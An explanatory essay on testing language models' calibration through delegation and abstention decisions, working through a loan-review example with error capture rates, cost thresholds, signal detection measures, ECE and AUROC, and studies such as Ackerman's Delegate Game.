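# Delegation and abstention as tests of calibration in language models

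## Delegation, abstention and calibration

A language model delegates when it hands a case to someone or something else to decide. For example, a model that classifies loan applications may answer "approve", "reject" or "send to a reviewer". If it sends an application to a reviewer, a loan officer decides, and the lender pays for the officer's time. Otherwise, no person looks at the file.

The applicant example comes from *Act or Escalate?*, in which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave such cases to eight models. They sampled 20,000 real applications to the lender LendingClub, half of them accepted and half rejected. They counted a prediction as right when it matched the lender's recorded decision, regardless of whether the loan was a good one. They use "escalate" for handing over a decision, where other papers use "defer".

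A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should delegate mainly the cases it would have got wrong and keep mainly those it would have got right. Researchers can check this for each case, which makes delegation a test of the model's confidence.

### Calibration and the sources of confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and does not show whether any single one is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated but useless to the lender. The delegation threshold is the probability of being right below which a case goes to the reviewer. The model would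 keep every application if the threshold were 0.6 and delegate every application if it were 0.8.

This model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can also have discrimination without calibration. If a calibrated model adds ten percentage points to every confidence value, the order of its cases stays the same, but a threshold of 0.8 now lets through applications on which it is right only 70% of the time. Discrimination determines whether the right files reach the loan officer, but a threshold fixed in advance may send too many or too few if the model is poorly calibrated.

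All of this requires a confidence value, and there are several ways to get one. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it puts 0.8 on "approve" and 0.2 on "reject", its confidence in approving is 0.8. For a longer answer of T tokens, the tester multiplies the tokens' probabilities and usually takes the T-th root of the product, because otherwise longer answers would tend to score lower just because of their length. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, and the tenth root of that product is 0.9. The model produces token probabilities without being asked for its confidence, though many commercial models do not expose them. The tester must also decide which tokens represent the answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this choice affects the result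 even on multiple-choice questions.

A tester can get a stated confidence without access to the model's internals, by asking for a number from 0 to 100 or offering a scale in words. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) includes a hybrid method called P(True), in which the model rates its own answer as 0 or 1 and the tester records the probability of the token "1" instead of the rating.

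The remaining common source of confidence scores is agreement between repeated samples. The tester gives the model the same application ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and if eight of the ten answers are "approve", the confidence is 0.8. The intuition in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is that a confident model gives stable answers. A model can also consistently give the same wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared answers across different models, which often err on different questions. Agreement can also be combined with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the majority answer among several samples and averages the confidence stated in the samples that agree with it.

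Researchers have not settled which source of confidence scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists conflicting findings: Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated scores better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement between samples better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the best source can depend on how it is measured, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which source was tested.

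Calibration also depends on whether the model has been post-trained. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's preferences between answers. Models without post-training are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-training damages this calibration even where it improves accuracy, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reads the earlier literature the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. Ordinary next-token training should produce calibrated answers on familiar kinds of question, provided the model can anticipate how its answers would be distributed before it writes anything. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, and long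 step-by-step reasoning undermines the condition because the model cannot anticipate what answer the reasoning will reach.

Many authors call a model without post-training a "base model". *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), for example, compares Llama 2-Base with Llama 2-Chat, the RLHF-trained version, and finds the chat model more sensitive to rewordings of a question. Authors who train or prompt a model to express uncertainty often use "base model" for the model before their intervention, which is usually a finished assistant. This ambiguity is harmful because "base models are well calibrated" is a fair summary for Llama 2-Base but may be quite false of the assistant a lender would start from. In work on delegation, "base model" is more useful as a term for the model before a step that makes its uncertainty explicit, and a model with no post-training is better called a "pretrained-only model".

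### What delegation is not

A model abstains when it declines to answer, whether or not anyone else then takes the case. If a model reviewing a loan application only answers "I don't know", the applicant has no decision, whereas passing the file to a loan officer will produce one, and its quality depends on the officer. The value of delegating therefore depends on both the model and the recipient, so a test of delegation has to specify the recipient.

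Models also decline for reasons other than uncertainty. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention broadly, as the refusal to answer a query, and separate three grounds for it: the query may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge or confidence to answer, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Only the second bears on calibration. If a clerk asks the model to guess an applicant's religion from the surname, the model may refuse however confident it is. If the page with the applicant's income is missing, the honest response is that the file does not settle the matter, and a reviewer with the same file could not settle it either. Counting either response as low confidence would distort the measurement of calibration.

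In practice, a model's reasons for abstaining are easily confused. When Kumaran and colleagues gave models the option to abstain alongside four possible answers, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the four, although every question had one. A model that abstained may have been unsure, or may have believed the warning. Their data favour uncertainty as the explanation, because confidence measured beforehand, without an option to abstain, predicted abstention far more strongly than the question's surface features or the availability of outside knowledge about it. Still, the prompt's wording concerns the question rather than the model, a problem that can be avoided by offering to refer the question to a reviewer instead.

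### From the reject option to learning to defer

Research on abstention predates language models. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the field to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman on classifiers that may withhold a decision. In Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. A decision with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should decide only when p is at least 1 − c. If a wrong loan decision costs $500 and a review costs $100, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

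The rule depends on p being right, so it faces what is now called the calibration problem. Chow assumed that the classifier has full knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes that this knowledge is usually unavailable in real problems. Fumera and colleagues later found that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones, and proposed several thresholds tied to the classes.

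Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because the recorded features do not determine it, as when two loan applicants have identical files but only one was accepted. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, such as an application from a kind of business that did not exist when the lender collected its records. Collecting more records with the same features would help the classifier with the new kind of business but not with the identical files.

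In selective prediction, the designer limits how often the model may decline, rather than setting a penalty for each abstention, and seeks the best accuracy on the remaining cases. If the loan officers can read 200 of every 1,000 files, the model should decline the 200 on which it is least confident. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, note that this framework assumes no downstream expert. It therefore does not consider what happens to the 200 files after the model declines them.

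In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a model that can output PASS. The penalty for passing is the loss the next decision-maker incurs on that case, whereas older methods used a fixed penalty. The authors prove that the two objectives coincide if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, so the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on an unpigmented form of the disease. A model with the reject option would pass on these cases, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the model's uncertain guess serves the patient better. For an existing classifier, they propose two thresholds on its score. This suits the lender, who could, for example, reject applications scoring below 0.3, approve those above 0.7, and send the rest to the officer.

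Mozannar and Sontag state the best possible rule for when only errors count and a review carries no extra penalty: the model should hand over a case when its probability of being right is no higher than the expert's on that case. A model that is 70% sure of an application should keep it if the officer gets such files right 60% of the time, and hand it over if the officer gets 90% right. The officer may well reach 90% because he or she has spoken to the applicant and the model has not. Mozannar and Sontag also show why building the classifier first and comparing confidence afterwards can be a mistake. A simple classifier trained alone uses its limited capacity on cases that the expert would have handled anyway.

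*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) finds that the rule for handing cases to a person must track whether that person's chance of being correct is above or below the model's own confidence. The more finely the person's skill varies from case to case, the finer the distinctions the rule must make. A model that keeps a doubtful application is therefore not necessarily wrong about its own chance of being correct, since it may have estimated, rightly or wrongly, that the officer's chance was lower.

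### Why researchers observe a choice

Asking a model for a numerical confidence removes the need for a reviewer, but the model may produce that number by imitating how people in its training data write about their own certainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that language models' self-reports deserve little trust because apparent introspection may be a pattern learned from introspective writing and fitted to the prompt. The numbers can also carry very little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked plainly for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so a lender who reviewed only the cases below a confidence threshold would review very few.

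Animals can't report their confidence as a number, so psychologists infer it from behaviour. In the rodent experiment that Kumaran (2026) uses as a template in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the animal judges which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. If it leaves mainly after wrong judgements, it has acted on something like confidence. Ackerman adapts this approach in his Delegate Game, where a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past performance is in the prompt. The aim is for the two to get as many questions right as possible, and the model gets no credit for expressing doubt in words.

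Stated confidence seems to be more than phrasing, though. Kumaran and colleagues found that it helped predict abstention in all four models they analysed, beyond what token probabilities predicted. In Kumaran's later experiments, models first answered and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining, and only then chose whether to show the answer to a user. Among the four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities tracked correctness more closely. A model's words and actions can therefore agree while both are poorly related to the truth, so a delegation test compares the choice with the correct answer as well as with the stated confidence.

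A model's decisions can also conflict with its stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models still answered almost everything, although their stated confidence was often far lower. This need not contradict Kumaran's result, since confidence may predict which questions a model abstains on even if the model doesn't raise its threshold for answering when the penalty rises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour may match its real confidence better than the number it states.

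A model's choice to decide or delegate shows only which side of a threshold its confidence fell on. A model may keep a bad application because it was overconfident, or because it would keep any application on which its confidence was above 55%. The way the tester offers the choice also matters. If a single prompt offers "approve", "reject" and "send to a reviewer", the tester can't see what the model would have decided on the applications it sent away, and needs a separate run in which the model must decide them all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid the extra run by asking for the prediction first and then, in a second turn, for the decision to act on it or escalate. The drawback is that the model has its own prediction in context when it makes that choice.

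## How delegation decisions are scored

To score delegation, a tester needs to know whether the model kept each case and whether its own answer would have been right. Suppose model B would get 200 of 1,000 loan applications wrong if it had to decide them all. When it can send applications to a loan officer, it delegates 120 of those 200 and 130 of the 800 it would get right.

### The table and its four rates

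| Model B | Delegated | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would be right | 130 | 670 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

B hands over 25% of all cases, which is its delegation rate. It hands over 120 of the 200 cases it would have got wrong, an error capture rate of 60%. It also hands over 130 of the 800 cases it would have got right, an unnecessary delegation rate of about 16%. It decides the other 750 cases itself and gets 670 of them right, a kept accuracy of 89.3%.

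Model A would get the same 200 applications wrong, but it delegates only 50 applications, including 30 of those 200. The table below compares both models with a lender who never delegates and a lender who delegates 250 applications at random.

| | Delegation rate | Error capture rate | Unnecessary delegation rate | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Model A | 5% | 15% | 2.5% | 82.1% |
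| Model B | 25% | 60% | 16.3% | 89.3% |
| Random 250 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 80.0% |

Random delegation catches about 50 errors, because a fifth of any random batch is wrong. B catches 120 with the same number of reviews. Under random delegation, the capture rate and the unnecessary delegation rate both equal the delegation rate, so a capture rate above the unnecessary delegation rate is the first sign that a model has chosen its cases skillfully.

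In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the "hallucination rate", the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, because it falls even when a model withholds answers at random. A lottery that withholds a quarter of decisions, for example, cuts the number of wrong decisions that reach applicants from 200 to 150. Overall accuracy instead penalizes all withholding, because it counts every withheld answer as an error. In the paper's example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5%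 of questions it was most confident about.

Comparing A and B fairly requires them to delegate at the same rate. A would have made errors on 60% of the files it delegated, against 48% for B, but this doesn't show that A is the better judge of its own mistakes. A delegated only 50 files, and B might have an even higher error rate on its own 50 most doubtful files. Zhang and colleagues match delegation rates by adjusting a confidence threshold until both systems answer the same number of questions.

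A low delegation rate also limits how many errors a model can capture. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which is 100% minus the error capture rate. It uses 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design. Reviewing a random 20% of the answers left 80% of the errors unreviewed. Even a perfect ranking would have left 60%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 errors. By the same arithmetic, A could have captured at most 25% of its errors with 50 delegations, and it captured 15%. B's 250 delegations could have covered all 200 of its errors.

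### Establishing what the model would have got wrong

To label delegated cases as ones the model would have gotten right or wrong, testers usually run all the cases separately without the option to delegate. Ackerman ran such a baseline on 447 science questions and 500 factual ones before his Delegate Game. When models kept a question in the game, their answers differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time, although nothing in the new prompt gave them a reason to change. A baseline label may therefore not apply to the answer a model would have given when it chose whether to delegate.

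A model's answers to an identical prompt can vary between runs, so a single run is a noisy label. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation "prediction noise" and observes that it persists even with a fixed random seed or less random sampling. The effect can be large on hard tasks. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem of a top-division programming contest in one run and none in another, which moved its rating by 1,348 points.

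Suppose that a model always gets 750 of the 1,000 applications right, always gets 150 wrong, and gets each of the remaining 100 right in half of its runs. One baseline run will show about 200 errors. A model with exact estimates of these odds might sensibly delegate 250 applications, the 150 it always gets wrong and the 100 it sometimes does. The tester would still count about 50 of these delegations as unnecessary, because the model happened to get those applications right in the baseline. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats such variation between runs as measurement error whenever an item has one true class, as each application does in the lender's records. Repeating the baseline ten times and recording how often the model is right on each application would identify the uncertain 100, but would take ten times as much computation.

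A comparison can also go wrong when an intervention changes the answers as well as the decision to withhold them. Zhang and colleagues therefore follow each question from before to after, noting whether a right answer stayed right, became wrong or disappeared, and likewise for wrong answers. If k is the share of questions the model still answers and r₀ is its original error rate, the error rate on the answered questions is

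r = r₀/k − G_ans − ((1 − k)/k) × G_dis.

G_ans is the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the model originally got wrong. Model B's answers stay the same, so its G_ans is 0. Its k is 0.75 and its G_dis is 0.48, so r is 0.267 − 0.160 = 0.107, which is 80 errors out of 750 kept files.

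They applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. When the trained model abstained, no one else answered the question. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the starting model had got wrong an average of 84.3% of the questions on which the trained model abstained. A separate confidence estimator, which measures how well repeated samples agree in meaning, reached 84.6% on the starting model at the same share of questions answered. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, so a tester would be wrong to credit its lower error rate to its choice of when to abstain. Testers can make the same mistake whenever they compare a model's delegation after training with its errors before training.

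Many abstention benchmarks don't need a baseline run because they fix in advance which questions a model should decline. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) removed the correct option from half of 2,900 multiple-choice questions and offered "I Don't Know/None of the Above" on all of them. They count an abstention on a question that still has its correct option as a false negative, even if the model would have answered it wrongly. In a delegation test, handing over a question the model would have answered wrongly counts as a success.

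On questions about Carnatic music, the strongest instruction to abstain raised the share of intact questions that GPT-4 Turbo declined from about 8% to about 31% (calculated from their reported rates). Right answers on these questions fell from 48% to 38%, and wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 31%. On balance, more than half of the extra "false negatives" replaced wrong answers.

Metrics with the same name can also count different things. In the definitions that Wen and colleagues collect, abstention recall is the number of abstentions on questions the model should decline, divided by those abstentions plus all wrong answers, including wrong answers to answerable questions. If a model abstains on an answerable question it would have got wrong, its recall rises and its abstention precision falls. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of abstention in Arctic science, uses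 this definition and cautions that it differs from recall restricted to questions without a valid answer.

Abstention on such benchmarks is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. Two models in *AbstentionBench* (2025) had average accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79 but abstention recalls of 0.43 and 0.67. Neither measure shows whether a model would delegate to a loan officer the cases it would otherwise get wrong. To test that, the tester needs to know which cases the model gets wrong when it decides alone.

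### Pricing errors and reviews

The rates do not say whether B's 130 unnecessary reviews are a fair price for 90 more captured errors than A. As in Chow's rule, the answer depends on what errors and reviews cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that a wrong decision by the model costs c_w, that a review costs c_ℓ, and that the reviewer is always right. The model should delegate when a review costs less than the expected error, (1 − p)c_w, where p is its probability of being right on the case. This gives

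p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

The delegation threshold is therefore 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost, or 75% if an error costs as much as four reviews. The threshold would be lower if the reviewer sometimes made mistakes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of possible answers, with p as the probability of the most likely one. It also allows the penalty to vary from case to case, so a lender could set a higher threshold for files that take the officer five minutes than for files that take an hour.

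The model only needs to know which side of the threshold p falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so a review is worth buying only if an error costs more than twice as much.

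With one review as the unit of cost and an error costing four, the policies in the example come to:

- no delegation: 200 errors × 4 = 800
- model A: 50 reviews + 170 errors × 4 = 730
- model B: 250 reviews + 80 errors × 4 = 570
- random delegation of 250 cases: 250 reviews + 150 errors × 4 = 850

Random delegation costs more than no delegation because each review has a one-in-five chance of removing an error that costs as much as four reviews, so the lender spends 1 to save 0.8 on average. B spends 200 more on reviews than A but removes 90 more errors, which saves 360. B costs less than A if an error costs more than about 2.2 reviews. Below that, A costs less because it delegates fewer files. Delegating exactly the 200 files the model would get wrong would cost only 200, and reviewing every file would cost 1,000.

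The threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the model's confidence equals p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in that confidence, in either direction. If a model adds ten percentage points to every probability, it wrongly keeps files on which its true chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. At 70%, keeping the file has an expected cost of 1.2 against 1 for a review, so the lender loses 0.2. If the model subtracts ten points, it wrongly delegates files between 75% and 85%. At 80%, the lender pays 1 for a review to avoid an expected error cost of 0.8, and again loses 0.2.

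The loss grows faster than the bias. Suppose that each ten-point band of probability near the threshold contains 100 files. A ten-point overestimate affects 100 files at an average loss of 0.2, or 20 in total. A twenty-point overestimate affects 200 files at an average loss of 0.4, or 80 in total. The loss also depends on how many cases lie near the threshold, and a bias that moves no case across it causes no loss. A bias could therefore go undetected on a test set of very easy and hopeless applications but cause large losses on ordinary ones.

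### Ability and willingness

B may have captured more errors than A because it recognises them better or because it delegates more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers report uncertain signals, separates these two explanations. It assumes that the model has some amount of doubt about each case and delegates when the doubt exceeds a cutoff. In the simplest version, doubt follows a bell curve among the cases the model would get wrong and another, with the same spread, among those it would get right.

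Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of that spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates, which for delegation become

d′ = z(capture rate) − z(unnecessary delegation rate)

c = −½ [z(capture rate) + z(unnecessary delegation rate)]

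where z turns a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 2.5% becomes about −1.96.

A's rates of 15% and 2.5% convert to z-scores of −1.036 and −1.960, which give a d′ of about 0.92 and a c of about 1.50. B's rates of 60% and 16.25% convert to 0.253 and −0.984, which give a d′ of about 1.24 and a c of about 0.37. A positive criterion c means reluctance to delegate. B is somewhat better than A at telling its errors from its right answers, and much more willing to delegate. Random delegation has a d′ of 0 at any delegation rate.

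The same formulas give the effect of each difference separately. If A kept its own sensitivity but adopted B's criterion, it would catch about 54% of its errors, and its loss would fall from 730 to about 640. If it had B's sensitivity but kept its own criterion, it would catch only about 19%, and its loss would be about 700. Greater willingness to delegate therefore reduces the loss by 90 on its own, and greater sensitivity reduces it by 30. Together they reduce it by 160, more than the sum, because greater sensitivity helps more when a model is more willing to delegate. No other criterion would bring A's loss noticeably below 640, so the remaining reduction of 70 requires greater sensitivity.

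Real models differ in this way too. Dong and colleagues compared gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. The models' balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to examples that need the tool and examples that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A developer who saw only the accuracies might try to make both models better at recognising when a tool is needed, although gemma-2-9b mainly needed to call it more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

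Willingness can also change without much change in ability. Dong and colleagues shifted it by adding a direction to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. On When2Call, this raised Mistral-24B's rate of calling the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three percentage points. They then trained four models, each on answers from its own shifted copy. On Dong and colleagues' own questions about whether to use a physical tool, the criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity.

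*DelegationBench* (2026) compares models' decisions to act or ask with those of human annotators. It also found that a more structured prompt changed how often models acted but did not improve their agreement with the annotators or their calibration against the annotators' votes.

Pairing the cases is another way to keep willingness from inflating a score. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for models that operate software, changing one detail in each pair so that the model should act on one version and refuse or ask on the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. The method needs cases that a tester can change from "act" to "abstain", and these are harder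 to create when the reason to delegate is that the model is likely to make a mistake.

The usual calculation of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) assumes that the curves have equal spread, and the results can be misleading if they don't. One pair of rates is enough to calculate both measures but not to check this assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a version that allows unequal spreads, but this requires measuring confidence at several levels, which a single choice to keep or delegate does not provide.

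Dong and colleagues add that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, so its values can't be compared across benchmarks. If the lender replaced half of the applications A answered correctly with easier ones, the average doubt on right answers would fall. The midpoint between the curves would then move, and A's criterion would change even if its cutoff did not.

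The formulas also fail at the extremes. If a model delegates nothing, both of its rates are zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which studies how the design of a confidence scale affects a model's ratings, refers to standard corrections for such proportions. A common one adds half a case to each delegated count and one case to each total. For a model that delegates none of the 1,000 applications, this gives rates of 0.5/201 and 0.5/801 and a d′ of about 0.42. A tester should still report this model's sensitivity as unknown, because the model has shown no ability to recognise its errors and the value comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the two groups.

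Research on people uses the same measure under different names. Psychologists call performance on the task "type 1" and the ability to judge one's own answers "type 2". In *How to measure metacognition*, a type 2 hit is high confidence in a correct answer and a type 2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. If keeping a case is treated as high confidence, d′ equals the d′ for delegation and the criterion only changes sign.

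*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) also recommends using meta-d′ to compare models with different accuracy. The ratio of meta-d′ to ordinary task sensitivity shows how much of the available information a model uses when judging its answers, with 1 as the ideal. The paper acknowledges that recent work disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of task performance.

### A calibrated model that never delegates

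A model that is 80% sure of every application and right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but, like the model that always reports 0.7, has no discrimination. At a threshold of 75% it delegates nothing, keeps all 200 errors and costs the lender 800. This follows the cost rule correctly, because each file has an expected error cost of 0.8, less than the price of a review. An error capture rate of zero is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and a tester who took the rate as a calibration score would mistake the model's lack of discrimination for poor calibration.

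In the reverse case, a model is 60% confident in its decision on every application it gets wrong and 80% confident on every application it gets right. At the same threshold, it delegates exactly the 200 applications it would get wrong, so its total penalty is only 200. Yet it is badly calibrated, because its accuracy is 0% when it is 60% confident and 100% when it is 80% confident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this fault. A tester groups answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of cases in its group. ECE is 0 for the model that is always 80% sure and 0.28 for the model that delegates perfectly, whose confidence and accuracy differ by 0.60 on 200 cases and by 0.20 on the other 800.

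AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A model that is always 80% sure scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a model that delegates perfectly scores 1. Testers need both AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) because neither can be calculated from the other. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.845 for an estimate of whether a model knows the answer.

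The curve behind AUROC plots the capture rate against the unnecessary delegation rate at every possible cutoff. A delegation test with one fixed choice gives a single point on that curve. Under the equal-spread assumption, A's point implies an AUROC of about 0.74 and B's about 0.81. Joining each point to the corners of the plot with straight lines avoids that assumption and gives lower values, 0.56 for A and 0.72 for B. A's value drops more because A delegated so few files that most of its curve has to be guessed.

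AUROC does not measure willingness. *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts it as an advantage that AUROC is unaffected by an observer's general preference for high or low confidence ratings. This helps when comparing ability, but if A and B had the same AUROC and different cutoffs, the lender would still pay different amounts for them.

A model's delegation rate depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, how high that confidence is, and where the model sets its threshold for delegating. Calibration affects the rate only by moving cases across that threshold. If the threshold is 75%, overconfidence that raises a case from 85% to 95% doesn't change the decision, although it increases the expected calibration error (ECE).

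A tester who has stated the penalties can still run a simple check on calibration. If a calibrated model follows a 75% threshold, it must be right on at least 75% of the cases it keeps, and it would have been right on less than 75% of those it delegates. Random delegation fails this check because the model would have been right on 80% of the delegated cases. B passes because it would have been right on 52% of the cases it delegated and was right on 89.3% of those it kept.

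A passes too, with 40% and 82.1%, even though it costs 160 more than B. These averages can't distinguish overconfidence from a low threshold. That requires a test that gives the model information about its chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran such a test on eight models and found that the chance at which they switched from delegating to deciding varied widely.

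## Whether delegation follows the model's own uncertainty

A model can delegate many of its errors without using its own confidence. Suppose long loan applications are harder for everyone, and a model sends every long file to the loan officer. Its error capture rate will exceed its unnecessary delegation rate, and its d′ will be above zero, even though it used only file length to decide. Such a model will decide a short file itself even when its confidence is low. The offer's wording can also drive the decision, since a model may delegate because the prompt mentions a reviewer.

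### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to separate a model's confidence from the apparent difficulty of a question. He used multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark and short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. He then made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, which gave him four question sets.

Each model first answers every question alone. Ackerman records whether each answer was right and, where the provider exposes them, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D.

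The game opens with an invented history of 50 other questions from the same set. The prompt lists the model's baseline answers to these questions without marking them right or wrong. It also shows whether a fictitious teammate got each question right, but not the teammate's answers. The model can therefore estimate the teammate's ability from these results, but has to estimate its own without a score.

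The model then sees a new question and either answers it or outputs a "T" to pass it to the teammate. To do well, it has to delegate less when the teammate is weak. Model B, for example, gets 80% of applications right alone, or 800 out of 1,000. Suppose it keeps its usual 750, of which it gets 670 right, and passes the other 250 to a teammate. If the teammate is right 80% of the time, the team gets 670 + 200 = 870 right. If the teammate is right only 40% of the time, the team gets 670 + 100 = 770 right, fewer than B would alone.

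Finally, Ackerman measures how closely the decision to delegate follows baseline correctness after controlling for surface features. He uses a partial correlation, which removes from both quantities whatever the control variables can predict and correlates what remains. The controls include subject area and human-rated difficulty for the science questions, topic and answer type for the factual ones, and length and the share of non-alphabetic characters for both. For models with visible token probabilities, he also controls for the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

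Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did on all four. For comparison, the ordinary correlation between delegating a case and being wrong on it is 0.40 for model B and 0.23 for model A.

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, gives a maximum of 0.32 for the ordinary correlation. This number partly depends on how readily a model delegates, although the report treats it as a measure of ability that does not. If A had chosen its 50 delegations perfectly, its correlation would still be only 0.46, because it would have answered another 150 questions itself and got them wrong. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect reluctance to delegate, which Ackerman attributes partly to post-training. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a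 teammate with a perfect record. Grok 3 was too willing to delegate, and passed questions to a teammate who had got 5 of 50 right.

Baseline correctness is also a poor stand-in for confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was only between 0.5 and 0.75, so even a model that acted perfectly on that signal would have delegated many questions it could answer. Ackerman therefore ran a second analysis using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the options:

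H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that gives each of four options a 25% probability has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. With the surface features controlled, the partial correlation between baseline entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This analysis covers only multiple-choice questions and models that expose their probabilities, but it suggests that some models act on their uncertainty between options more consistently than one would infer from the 0.3.

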